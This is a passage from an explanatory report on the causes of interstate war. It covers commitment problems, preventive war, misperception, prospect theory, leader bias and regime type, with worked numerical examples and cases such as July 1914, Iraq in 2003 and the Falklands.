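Powell argued that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem, because the two sides could draw lots instead of fighting. Suppose a throne is worth 1 to each side, A would win a war for it with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a quarter of its value. War is then worth 0.45 to A and 0.30 to B. A draw with the same odds is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, so both would prefer it. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing, and it could still get 0.45 by fighting. The draw therefore works only if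 the loser accepts the result. Powell applied the same reasoning to leaders who enjoy risk, since a draw would give them the gamble without the destruction.

Other prizes can be divided but make whoever holds them stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. Fearon suggested that the war, which both sides wanted to avoid, may have happened partly because Stalin could not credibly promise to stop at the islands.

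Fearon later found that this problem is less common than it seems. If each small piece of land changes the odds of victory only slightly, the stronger side can take a little at a time, and the other will always do at least as well by giving way as by fighting. War requires a sudden jump in strength, such as one gained by controlling a mountain pass. Powell showed that how large the jump must be depends on who is dissatisfied and who makes the offers. In some cases any jump can lead to war. In others it must be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy, so if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

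### How such a war can end

A state that fights because it cannot trust a future promise may still stop before destroying its opponent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, proposed that fighting can remove its own cause by using up what there is to capture. They counted 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 and found that 67 ended short of total military victory.

In a small case of the model, two equal states each have 7 units of resources, and each loses 1 in a battle. A surprise attack has a 20% chance of destroying the other side, in which case the attacker takes all 12 remaining units. If the attack fails, they make peace with 6 units each. The expected value of attacking is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, which is more than the 7 each already has, so they fight. If neither side is destroyed, each has 6 units left, and the expected value of attacking again is 0.2 × 10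 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. This is no better than keeping the 6, so peace can hold.

In longer versions of the model, the costs can exceed the value of everything the two sides were fighting over and leave both worse off than when they began. This can happen even if neither government miscalculates, because both know from the start how the war is likely to go but neither can safely stop earlier.

### July 1914

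German leaders in 1914 believed that Russia was growing dangerously strong. They had reason to fear this even if they didn't expect a Russian invasion, because a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which German and Austrian leaders worried would destabilize Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack. But nobody could have enforced the promise, and Austria would have had to tolerate more Russian pressure once Russia was stronger.

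The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon doubted that German leaders' fear of decline caused the war in 1914 by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria punish Serbia. But he thought this fear had made them much more willing to risk war.

In the earlier example of the risky demand, suppose A's expected decline makes every peaceful outcome worth 0.1 less to A but doesn't change the value of war. A will then make the risky demand as long as the chance of facing a tough opponent is no higher than about 83%, instead of 62.5%.

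German leaders hoped Russia would stay out, but they might have chosen war even if they had known it would fight. They may have preferred an easy victory over Serbia to a general war, and a general war to waiting. They did not clearly foresee that both Russia and Britain would fight, so we don't know whether they would have gone to war anyway. On 26 July, as the German ambassador in London began to warn that Britain might join the war, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg worried that Britain and France might take German mobilization for a bluff and answer it with a "counterbluff". Because German leaders both feared decline and misread their opponents, we cannot tell from 1914 whether either alone would have led to war.

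The case for a first-strike advantage as the main cause is weaker. European leaders apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July. Fearon also noted that these military concerns arose late in the crisis and that leaders still saw political disadvantages in striking first. He thought the perceived advantage mainly narrowed the range of possible deals, so that relatively few shows of resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

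### When peace itself is expensive

The models so far leave out what governments spend on the forces that deter an attack. Powell showed that this expense can lead to war even if power is not shifting. Suppose two patient states must spend 12% and 10% of their combined resources on arms every year to keep the peace. If a war would permanently destroy 20% of those resources and allow the winner to disarm, at least one of them would rather fight. Both would do even better if they disarmed together, but each would then be tempted to rearm and attack.

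In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the United States had to pay for deterrence indefinitely, the burden might lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The government might then have to consider whether it had a duty to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Eisenhower seems to have thought that deterrence would work but worried about its cost. The United States did not start that war, so the letter shows only that a president took this argument for war seriously.

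Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists the costs of peace as a separate cause of war. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, uses them to explain the Iraq War of 2003, arguing that the costs of arming had made peace costlier than war. He makes similar arguments linking sanctions to the revolts inside Iraq after the Gulf War, and the extraction of wealth to the American War of Independence.

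*Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* (Coe and Dalton, 2023) compares national military spending with war costs projected from case studies and battle deaths. Its conclusion, stated in the title, makes it more plausible that peace can be very costly. But governments wouldn't necessarily save money by fighting, because most states have more than one possible enemy and would still need an army after defeating one of them.

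### A rival that may be arming in secret

A rising state often chooses to become stronger, for example by developing nuclear weapons. If its rival could see this and would respond by attacking, the state would have good reason not to start. The danger of war is greater when the rival cannot tell whether the state is arming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modeled this problem and applied the model to Iraq. According to a summary on the blog Duck of Minerva by a scholar whose work they had challenged, investments in arms change the balance of power only after a delay, during which the other side can launch a preventive war.

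The two-year example can also show how suspicion leads to an attack. Suppose war costs A 0.2, and its chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.3 if B is secretly arming but stay at 0.7 otherwise. If B gives A this year's whole prize, A attacks only if it thinks the chance that B is arming is above 75%. If B offers 0.8 instead, and the offer reveals nothing about its plans, A attacks at any chance above 25%. At 30%, A's attack is consistent with its beliefs even though B is probably not arming.

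Another contributor to Duck of Minerva disputed that uncertainty could explain the Iraq War. Weapons inspections make a secret programme more costly, so they can give credibility to a promise not to build weapons. The contributor wrote that Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations shortly before the war, and the Bush administration ignored them. If so, an explanation of the war has to show why the United States passed up a chance to reduce its uncertainty. Coe's argument about the cost of containing Iraq is one possible answer, and the aims of particular leaders are another.

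### Why do most shifts in power pass without war?

The relative power of states is always changing, but few of these changes lead to war. Powell's condition explains much of this, because most shifts are slow and a war between major powers would destroy a great deal. Even when a shift is large and rapid, two states in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model can still make peace if each can credibly threaten to punish a surprise attack with a long enough war.

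Governments can also reduce the danger. Fearon pointed out that a rising state may want to limit its own growth or give some of its gains to others. European powers sometimes did this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) review other ways to avoid a preventive war. The declining state can start low-level conflicts that slow its rival's rise, or the two sides can use capital markets. In the two-year example with a cost of war of 0.2, A wanted just over 1.1 in the first year to stay at peace, but B had only 1 to give. B could pay the difference if it could borrow a little more than 0.1 against its future share.

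Liu and Wen propose that a rising state can keep the peace by leaving trade barriers in place. Suppose barriers halve this year's prize, B will remove them next year if there is peace, and a war would make them permanent. With the same cost of 0.2, A now expects 0.5 from attacking and up to 0.6 from waiting, so it waits. Liu and Wen apply this idea mainly to trade wars and use it to interpret US-China relations. Smaller gains from trade are less certain to restrain a government that fears for its survival.

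These replies explain why power can shift peacefully, but they also make the theory harder to test. We can always explain a war afterwards by supposing that the declining state expected a steep decline, and explain peace by supposing that it expected a mild one. A fair test needs evidence of what leaders expected before they decided, because two governments in the same position may choose differently if one is more pessimistic about its future.

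## How do leaders misjudge what an attack will bring?

Many psychologists and political scientists think leaders' forecasts are biased towards war, meaning that leaders are too optimistic about an attack more often than they are too pessimistic. Even without this bias, forecasting errors would cause some wars and prevent others.

### Seeing what one expects

The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed fourteen such patterns (Jervis 1968, *Hypotheses on Misperception*). The first is that leaders fit new information into beliefs they already hold. He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People took longer to identify these cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once they had recognised one, they spotted others much faster.

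In 1940 the British and Norwegian governments detected German ships moving towards Norway, but expected them to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The routes to the Atlantic and to Norway began the same way, so the ships' course seemed to confirm this expectation, and the invasion of Norway surprised both governments.

It can be rational to fit new evidence to existing beliefs. No theory explains every observation, and a government that changed its view of a rival with each new report would be easy to deceive. Jervis still thought leaders err more often by keeping a view too long than by dropping it too soon. But he warned against assuming that people who turned out to be right had handled the evidence better. Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing view of Hitler, just as Chamberlain did.

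### How rivals look, and how we look to them

Leaders tend to see other states as more hostile and more centrally directed than they are. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle the dispute there. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy, so each grew more suspicious.

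Leaders also misjudge how much they influence what a rival does. They credit their own influence when the rival does something welcome, but when it does something hostile, they blame its motives and overlook the possibility that it fears them. A government that isn't hiding its intentions tends to assume that others can see them.

*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon 2009) gives an example from the Korean War. American-led forces advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, with no intention of invading China. The American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, later wrote as though the Chinese could not have doubted that intention. China had warned that it would intervene, and it then sent almost 800,000 troops.

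Jervis added that leaders would not necessarily do better by correcting for their suspicion, because one mistake may do much more harm than the other. Suppose that trusting an aggressor would do 100 units of harm, while treating a harmless rival as an enemy would do 10, through arms spending and tension. Treating the rival as an enemy is then the better choice whenever the chance that it is an aggressor exceeds about 9%, so a government can reasonably act on a suspicion it knows is probably wrong. But if hostility towards a harmless rival might start a war, and so does 50 units of harm on average, the threshold rises to about 33%.

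### Does weakness invite attack, or do threats provoke it?

In the deterrence model, an aggressor attacks when it thinks the defender lacks strength or resolve. Concessions encourage it to demand more, so the defender should stand firm. In the spiral model, neither side wants a war. One side arms because it is afraid. The other knows that it poses no threat itself, so it takes this as a sign of aggression and arms in turn, and each threat increases the danger.

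Jervis observed that during the Cold War, supporters of the two models disagreed mainly about Soviet intentions and much less about how states behave in general. Each view was also shaped by an earlier war. Many diplomats of the 1930s believed that misunderstandings had caused the First World War, and they tried to avoid repeating them with Hitler. After that failed, their successors were quicker to see an adversary as another Hitler.

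Most of what a government sees in a crisis fits both models equally well. A rival that arms after a threat may be frightened, or it may have planned to arm anyway. A rival that asks for more after a concession may have noticed weakness, or it may still feel unsafe. People often count such evidence as proof of the model they already believe.

As long as Hitler demanded only areas where Germans lived, he might have had unlimited ambitions or might have wanted only to unite the Germans. If a British minister thought these explanations equally likely, and a demand for a German-speaking area was 80% likely under either, the demand should not have changed his mind. In March 1939, Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, which was non-German land. If such a seizure was 80% likely under unlimited ambitions but only 5% likely if he wanted only to unite the Germans, it should have raised the minister's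 estimate that Hitler's ambitions were unlimited from 50% to 94%.

To tell the models apart, a government therefore has to look for ways a frightened state would act differently from an aggressor. It could offer a guarantee that makes the rival safer without helping it attack, and see whether the rival accepts. It could also ask whether the rival's demands would make the rival safer, or pull back some forces and see whether the rival does the same.

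These tests take time, and an aggressor can pretend to be frightened. Jervis wondered how Britain would have reacted if Hitler had left Czechoslovakia alone for a while and made his demands on Poland first. His actions would then still have fitted both explanations. A government that cannot tell which model applies has good reason to follow Schelling's advice and pair its threat with an assurance.

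### When leaders need the attack to work

Jervis doubted that wishful thinking was as common as people believed, because leaders who seemed to see what they wanted had often just seen what they expected. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein gave leaders' needs a much larger role. In *Rational Deterrence Theory* (Lebow and Stein 1989), they argued that case studies contradict what theories of deterrence generally assume, which is that attackers choose sensible means to their ends, take risks for gain, face no domestic constraints, and know whether they are the challenger or the defender.

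They argue that many leaders attack because they feel they must, even when they have no good opportunity. A government in trouble at home or abroad decides that only a challenge to its rival can save it. It then persuades itself that the challenge will succeed and discounts warnings that it will fail. This error is called a motivated bias because it serves a need. Lebow had earlier studied crises in which a government challenged a rival and expected it to back down. The rival had usually made its commitment clear and shown that it would fight, and most challengers ended up either retreating or going to war.

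Egypt misjudged how Israel would respond when it started a war of attrition in 1969. Its leaders could neither accept Israel's occupation of the Sinai nor retake it by force. They expected to inflict heavy casualties on Israel, but also expected Israel to avoid escalating in order to limit its casualties. Heavy casualties would give Israel a reason to escalate, and it went on to bomb deep inside Egypt.

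Motivated bias makes a desperate attacker harder to deter than the inequality suggests. The desperate attacker in the first section would attack if it put the chance of retaliation at 58% or less. If the real chance is 70%, an accurate estimate would deter it, but its desperation may lead it to believe the chance is only 30%. A stronger threat may add to the pressure that produced this belief.

Lebow and Stein worked mostly with cases in which deterrence had failed, so their evidence cannot show how often leaders under similar pressure took a threat seriously. An attack also does not by itself show that a leader was biased, because one who soberly judged that peace would be worse than war would attack too. Contradictory beliefs, like Egypt's in 1969, are better evidence of bias, because a bad situation can explain why a government takes a risk but not why it expects two incompatible things.

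### Gambling to avoid a loss

Leaders may take too much risk even when their forecasts are accurate. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people choosing between risks judge each outcome as a gain or a loss compared with a reference point, usually what they already have, and that losses affect them more strongly than gains of the same size.

Suppose you must choose between losing $900 for certain and taking a 90% chance of losing $1,000. The average loss is $900 either way, but a large majority of people take the gamble. If the choice is instead between a certain gain of $850 and a 90% chance of winning $1,000, a large majority take the $850, even though the gamble is worth $900 on average.

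Kahneman and Renshon give two reasons why people gamble to avoid a sure loss. Each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before, so losing $1,000 feels only slightly worse than losing $900. People also give extra weight to certainty, which makes a sure loss especially unpleasant and a sure gain especially attractive. They think the second reason is probably more important.

A potential attacker might be certain to lose 50 if it stays at peace, but lose either 100 or nothing if it attacks. If it just compares average losses, it attacks when the chance of losing 100 is below 50%. If losing 100 feels only 1.6 times as bad as losing 50, it attacks when that chance is below 62.5%, and a dislike of sure losses raises this threshold further.

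The theory also predicts that a satisfied government will be more cautious than the average outcome would suggest. Most people refuse a coin toss that could win them $200 or lose them $100, although they would gain $50 on average. So a satisfied attacker should be easier to deter than the first section's table suggests, and a desperate one should be harder.

Fearon's argument that a deal always exists assumed that governments do not seek risk. Prospect theory suggests that two rivals may both come to do so. After one state seizes territory from another, the winner soon sees the territory as its own, while the loser still sees it as something to recover. Each then sees a compromise as a loss and may gamble to avoid it.

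### Do most biases favour hawks?

Risk-seeking in the face of losses is one of seven biases that Kahneman and Renshon discuss. They argue that almost all the biases psychologists have found favour hawks. Hawks, as they use the term, are people who tend to be suspicious and aggressive in a conflict, and less trusting when the two sides try to end it.

| Bias | The error | Its effect in a conflict |
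|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | People overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects | Both sides expect to win, or to do well in negotiations |
| Fundamental attribution error | People explain what others do by their character and neglect their circumstances | A rival's hostile acts seem to show its nature, and its friendly acts seem forced |
| Illusion of transparency | People think others can read their intentions more easily than they can | A peaceful government sees little need to reassure its rival |
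| Loss aversion | Giving something up hurts more than getting it pleases | Each side's own concessions look larger than the other's |
| Risk-seeking in losses | People gamble to avoid a sure loss | The losing side fights on |
| Pseudo-certainty | People treat an outcome as certain when it depends on an earlier event that may not happen | Leaders plan for the war and neglect the chance of avoiding it |
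| Reactive devaluation | People think less of a proposal because a rival made it | Reasonable offers fail |

Evidence for the attribution error includes an experiment in which people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew the writer had been told which side to take, they thought the essay reflected the writer's own opinion.

Kahneman and Renshon illustrate pseudo-certainty with Israel's debate in the 1970s about returning the Sinai to Egypt. Israeli hawks stressed how valuable the territory would be in a war, and paid less attention to whether returning it would make war less likely. Suppose returning it would raise Israel's chance of losing a war, if one broke out, from 10% to 20%, but cut the chance of war from 50% to 10%. Israel's overall chance of losing a war would fall from 5% to 2%.

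The experiments behind the list were not about conflicts between states, and Kahneman and Renshon offer the biases as hypotheses to check against what leaders believed at the time. They accept that hawks are sometimes right, and wish that more politicians in the 1930s had blamed Hitler's actions on his character. They are also less sure of optimism's effect before a conflict has begun, since leaders can be too optimistic about negotiations as well. Loss aversion is on the list because it discourages concessions, but it also makes people refuse favourable gambles, so a government content with what it has may stay out of a war. Their claim is therefore more convincing for governments already in a conflict or facing a loss than for governments in general.

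### Testing overconfidence

In 2006, Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues used a wargame to test the link between overconfidence and attack more directly. Students and other people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, played the leaders of fictional countries. Before the game, they ranked themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds, they divided their wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash, and chose whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. The researchers paid them to take part and promised a bonus for winning, which was possible with several strategies.

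Kahneman and Renshon report that players generally expected to do better than they did, and that those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident. The effect was statistically significant only for men. Overconfidence and aggression went together in the game, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, and no player had a real country at stake.

A large randomised trial gives little support to the idea that testosterone explains the difference between men and women. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (2025) compared men who received the hormone with men who received a placebo. It found no significant difference on any of eight measures, including risk aversion, loss aversion and willingness to compete, although earlier studies had reported such effects. The trial did not measure overconfidence about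 war.

There is now much better evidence that officials are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were more overconfident when they believed a statement than when they doubted it. Members of the public who took the same survey did about as well.

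Errors of this size could easily make a risk that seems sensible foolish. In the earlier example, a government could take a safe 0.65 or demand 0.90 and risk war. Suppose that war would be worth −0.4 to the government, and that it is 90% sure its opponent will give way. It then expects 0.77 from the risky demand, so it chooses that over the safe option. If opponents in such cases give way only 57% of the time, the demand is really worth 0.34, which is less than the 0.65 it could have had safely.

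The officials Friedman surveyed answered quickly, and they might take more care over a war. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. Friedman also cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident in 1,514 forecasts they had made in their work, though other studies of analysts gave mixed results. Careful procedures may therefore correct much of the error, but leaders don't always use them. Friedman argues that the Bush administration relied largely on intuition about what would follow an invasion of Iraq.

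Overconfidence may have advantages. *Fortune Favours the Bold* simulated competing states on a computer and found that unbiased states that attacked only when they were overwhelmingly stronger missed many conflicts they would probably have won. But boldness benefits a state only if it can survive the wars it loses, so this result is a poor reason to be overconfident about nuclear retaliation.

### Were these decisions rational after all?

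The realist political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato think psychologists have greatly exaggerated the irrationality of states. In their 2023 book *How States Think*, they examined ten decisions that scholars often call irrational, including Germany's in July 1914 and Japan's to attack Pearl Harbor, and judged all ten rational. They found four other decisions irrational, among them the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

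Gluck (2023) explains in *What Makes a State Rational?* that Mearsheimer and Rosato judge a state's rationality by how it made its decision and ignore how the decision turned out. To count as rational, the state must put its survival first. Its leaders must rely on a credible theory of international politics, one with realistic assumptions, consistent logic and supporting evidence, and must reach the decision through open and vigorous debate. Mearsheimer and Rosato don't require leaders to weigh probabilities, because they think nobody can know these in international politics.

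This standard differs from all three meanings of "rational" in the first section. It comes closest to the third, the good of the country, because a leader who gambled with the state's survival to stay in office would fail it. But leaders who want the state to survive can still ruin it after an open debate.

A credible theory of how a rival will behave doesn't guarantee that leaders will choose consistently. It may predict that the rival will resist, but not how likely retaliation is, and an attacker's best option often depends on whether that chance is 5% or 50%. Gluck points out that leaders can know some dangers are more likely than others even if they can't measure the probabilities exactly. For example, the United States has more reason to prepare for a terrorist attack than for a British invasion of Massachusetts.

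The standard provides some check on whether beliefs fit the evidence, since it rules out discredited theories and suppressed debate. But leaders with a sound general theory can still badly misjudge what a particular enemy will do. Debate may not help much either. In *Thinking Like a State* (Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo 2023), an exchange about the book, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo cites experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues in which groups were as biased as individuals. She also describes a survey experiment with 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament. How credible they found a signal in a crisis depended on their general views of foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

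Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that people answering survey questions take less care than leaders deciding on war. They also say that psychologists have offered only anecdotal, not systematic, evidence that mental shortcuts drove the famous decisions. They object that Yarhi-Milo gave no evidence for her suggestion that Putin took more risk over Ukraine because he saw himself as losing. This objection is fair to raise against many uses of prospect theory, because once we know that a leader gambled, it is easy to assume he felt he was losing.

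Their own evidence has a similar gap. They count Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as rational. Yarhi-Milo points to the televised meeting of Putin's Security Council a few days before the invasion, where nobody disagreed with him, and argues that their definition gives no way to distinguish a real debate from a staged one. Gluck finds that, in their account of the American escalation in Vietnam, they report that President Johnson met his advisers but give almost no detail of the discussions. Even if all ten decisions meet their standard of rationality, the leaders may have badly misjudged what would follow.

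### A lost gamble is not proof of a mistake

A leader who puts the chance of retaliation at 5% and then suffers it may simply have been unlucky. If a hundred leaders each correctly estimate a 5% chance, about five will still suffer retaliation, and historians will write mostly about those five.

Retaliation is still evidence that a leader underestimated the risk, but how sure we should be also depends on how much we trusted his estimate beforehand. Suppose he put the chance of retaliation at 5%, and we thought the real chance was equally likely to be 5% or 50%. Retaliation is ten times as likely if the real chance was 50%, so once it happens we should be 91% sure that he was wrong. If we had good grounds beforehand to be 95% sure that his estimate was right, we should put the chance that he was wrong at only 34%.

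The usual way to separate bad luck from bad judgement is to check many forecasts together, as Friedman did. Wars are too rare for this, and leaders seldom write down probabilities. Historians can instead look for signs of bias that don't depend on the outcome. One sign is that leaders held beliefs that contradicted each other. Another is that they grew more optimistic after committing to the attack, even though they had learned nothing new. A third is that advisers who saw the same reports, but had less need for the attack to succeed, expected a worse result.

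Even a proven misjudgement may not have caused the war. Levy (1983) also examines this separate problem in *Misperception and the Causes of War*. In the first section's example, the attacker put the chance of retaliation at 5% when it was really 50%. A comfortable attacker would have stayed at peace had it known the true figure, but a desperate one would have attacked anyway because 50% was still below its limit.

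## Why would a leader risk a disaster for the country?

So far this report has mostly treated the state as a single actor that gains and loses as a whole. But the people who decide on a war seldom suffer from it in proportion to what they gain. A leader may therefore attack even when his country could live comfortably at peace.

Suppose a war offers a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 1 and costs the country 0.8. On average, the country loses 0.2. If its leader would keep half the prize and bear only a tenth of the cost, he expects

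0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22

So he gains from a war that harms his country, even if he and his enemy both know all these numbers.

### Political bias

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* defines a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. The leader in the example has a bias of 5, while a leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country would. Bias can also come from gains other than plunder. A general may gain power from a war, and a president may find it easier to win re-election during one. Leaders can have a bias below 1, for example if they would lose office after a defeat.

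In the example, an unbiased leader would attack only if the war cost the country less than 0.6. A bias of 5 raises that limit to 3, which is still far too low to explain an attack that would cost the country a hundred times the prize. To gain from such a war, a leader who keeps half the prize would have to bear less than 0.3% of the cost. He might bear that little of the harm from sanctions or the deaths of conscripts, but probably not of the harm from a nuclear attack on his capital.

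### Can the victim buy peace?

Jackson and Morelli's model also includes what the attacker may lose to its victim. In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning. War destroys 10 of each country's wealth, and the winner takes another 40 from the loser.

The attacker can expect 20 in spoils, which its leader values at 20 times his bias, B. He weighs this against an expected loss of 30, made up of the 10 that war destroys and a 50% chance of losing 40. He attacks if B is above 1.5.

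If the victim's leader is unbiased, he expects war to cost his country 10, because its equal chances of winning 40 and losing 40 cancel out. He will therefore pay up to 10 for peace. Jackson and Morelli assume that the attacking leader keeps the same share of a payment as of the spoils, so he will accept any payment of at least 20 − 30/B.

| Bias of the attacking leader | Smallest payment he will accept | Result |
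|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | Peace without a payment |
| 2 | 5 | Payment prevents war |
| 3 | 10 | Payment just prevents war |
| 4 | 12.5 | War, because the victim will pay at most 10 |

A payment can thus prevent a war if the victim would pay at least the minimum the attacking leader will accept to avoid fighting. If neither leader is biased and the recipient can commit to peace, such a payment always exists. When both leaders in the example have a bias of 3, both prefer war and no payment can stop it.

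Who receives the money also matters, because a payment that would easily compensate the country may do little for the leader who decides on war. The leader in the first example would accept 0.44 if he could keep half of it, and the victim would gladly pay that to avoid a 60% chance of losing 1. If the money went to the treasury and he benefited from only a tenth of it, he would want 2.2, more than twice what the prize is worth.

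If the attacker can't commit to peace, a larger payment may be worse than a smaller one. A payment gives the attacker more to lose and leaves less to take from the victim, but the attacker can also spend it on weapons. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 10 raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and the attacker still goes to war. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and keeps the peace.

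Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, point out that the usual argument for a peaceful deal assumes no limits on what one state can pay another. The threatened state may not have enough to give. If the attacking leader wants protection from his own generals, it may also have nothing to offer him.

### Why citizens might choose such a leader

A biased leader can be useful to his country as long as the other side pays. In the example with wealth of 100, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 can get 10 from an unbiased opponent without fighting. Each country would like to be the only one with such a leader, because if both have one, they go to war.

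Citizens may even accept some risk of war for this advantage. Suppose they choose a leader before they know whether the spoils for the winner of a war would be 40 or 60. A leader with a bias of 2 always gets a payment, worth 5 if the spoils are 40 and 10 if they are 60. A leader with a bias of 3 gets 10 if the spoils are 40. If they are 60, he demands almost 17, the victim refuses, and his country loses an average of 10 in the war that follows. Citizens who are more than 80% sure the spoils will be 40 do better with the more biased leader, although they may end up in a war that none of them wanted.

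Jackson and Morelli suggest that bias helps explain why democracies rarely fight each other. If elections and other checks make leaders less biased, two democracies should usually find a deal. But the deal depends on the absence of bias rather than on democracy itself, and an elected government may also be biased if the voters it needs would lose little in a war.

### Gambling for resurrection

Voters or party elites could discourage reckless wars by removing leaders who lose them, but Downs and Rocke (1994) show in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* that they would sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky. The public usually knows much less than the leader about whether a war was a sensible risk, so it has to judge him by how the war turned out. Downs and Rocke also show that the threat of removal gives a leader a reason to continue a war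 that is going badly.

Suppose a government can end a losing war now and accept a loss of 10. If it fights on, it has a 20% chance of recovering and losing nothing, and an 80% chance of losing 40. The country would lose 32 on average by fighting on, so it should stop. But if the leader will keep office only if the war turns around, fighting on gives him a 20% chance of keeping it, while stopping gives him none. Downs and Rocke call this gambling for resurrection. The public could promise to forgive leaders who stop early, but then leaders would have less reason to avoid starting reckless wars.

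Their argument concerns leaders who continue a war, but it can be extended to leaders who start one, if they expect to lose power anyway. Suppose a leader has a 70% chance of losing office if he stays at peace. If he attacks, he has a 40% chance of victory, which would cut his risk of losing office to 10%, and a 60% chance of defeat, which would certainly remove him. His overall risk if he attacks is 64%, so he is slightly more likely to keep office by going to war.

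That changes if losing office after a defeat is much worse for him than losing it in peacetime. Suppose he would retire quietly in peacetime, a loss of 1, but go to prison after a defeat, a loss of 10. His expected loss is then 0.7 at peace and about 6 at war, so peace is better for him. If his opponents at home would imprison him in either case, his expected loss is 7 at peace and 6.4 at war, so attacking is again the better choice for him.

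### What happens to leaders who lose

In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argued that democratic leaders usually lose office after a defeat but seldom suffer anything worse. Highly repressive dictators can often survive a moderate defeat, though not a disastrous one. Leaders of regimes in between, which exclude much of the population from power but can't fully repress it, risk exile, prison or death after either kind of defeat, so they have little reason to settle for a moderate one. Goemans used this to explain why Germany's leaders kept pursuing large aims in the First World War after their chances of victory had worsened.

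*Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), which Goemans wrote with Giacomo Chiozza, extended the argument to the start of conflicts. Leaders who lose office by regular means, such as an election, mostly remain free, while those removed by a coup or revolt are usually exiled, imprisoned or killed. Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at risk of forcible removal were more likely to start international conflicts, while leaders who expected a regular exit were less likely to. A threatened leader can use a war to send officers who threaten him to the front or to attack a neighbour that shelters his opponents. The finding fits the theory but doesn't prove that the risk of removal causes conflict, because unstable countries may also have more disputes with their neighbours.

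Dictatorships also differ in who can punish the leader. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), by the political scientist Jessica Weeks, compares three kinds. In a personalist regime, nobody around the leader can reliably restrain or remove him, and the traits that help these leaders gain power also make them readier to use force. In a military junta, other officers can punish the leader, but they tend to be less sceptical of force than civilians. In a civilian regime with a powerful elite, the people who can remove the leader are also wary of war. Weeks found that these civilian regimes were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

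The result for juntas is open to dispute because military governments tend to arise in countries that already face territorial threats. Once a statistical comparison accounts for those threats, the link between military rule and starting conflicts may disappear.

The danger of punishment can make leaders cautious or reckless, depending on whether they can escape it by staying at peace. A party boss whose colleagues will remove him only for a failed war has good reason to avoid one, while a ruler who expects a coup next month does not. Weeks and Goemans seem to disagree about the effect of punishment, but they can both be right because it differs between these cases.

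### Argentina and the Falklands

On 2 April 1982, Argentina's military junta seized the Falkland Islands, which Britain had held since 1833 and Argentina claimed as the Malvinas. Britain sent a naval task force and retook them by 14 June. About 650 Argentines and 255 British servicemen died. Weeks includes this junta among her cases in *Dictators at War and Peace*.

The junta had reasons to want a success. Inflation was above 100% a year and the economy was shrinking. The armed forces also had reason to fear that a civilian government would investigate the thousands of people they had killed or made to disappear since 1976. On 30 March, trade unions held a large demonstration against the government in Buenos Aires, and the police broke it up violently. Three days later, crowds gathered there to cheer the landing.

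The junta decided to invade on 26 March, four days before the demonstration, so the demonstration did not prompt the decision, even though this looks like a diversionary war, which a government starts to distract people from trouble at home. The navy had begun planning in December 1981. Its commander, Admiral Jorge Anaya, had long wanted to take the islands, and he backed General Leopoldo Galtieri's rise to the presidency that month. The original plan was to invade later in 1982 if negotiations failed. The junta acted sooner after a quarrel over Argentine scrap workers on South Georgia, another British island, because it feared that Britain would reinforce the area.

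Taylor Fravel, in *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), concluded that domestic unrest does little to explain Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falklands. The timing supports him against the simplest account, that unrest prompted the invasion, but it doesn't rule out domestic politics as a motive. The economy was already in trouble in December 1981, and a new president could see the appeal of a popular victory before any riots began.

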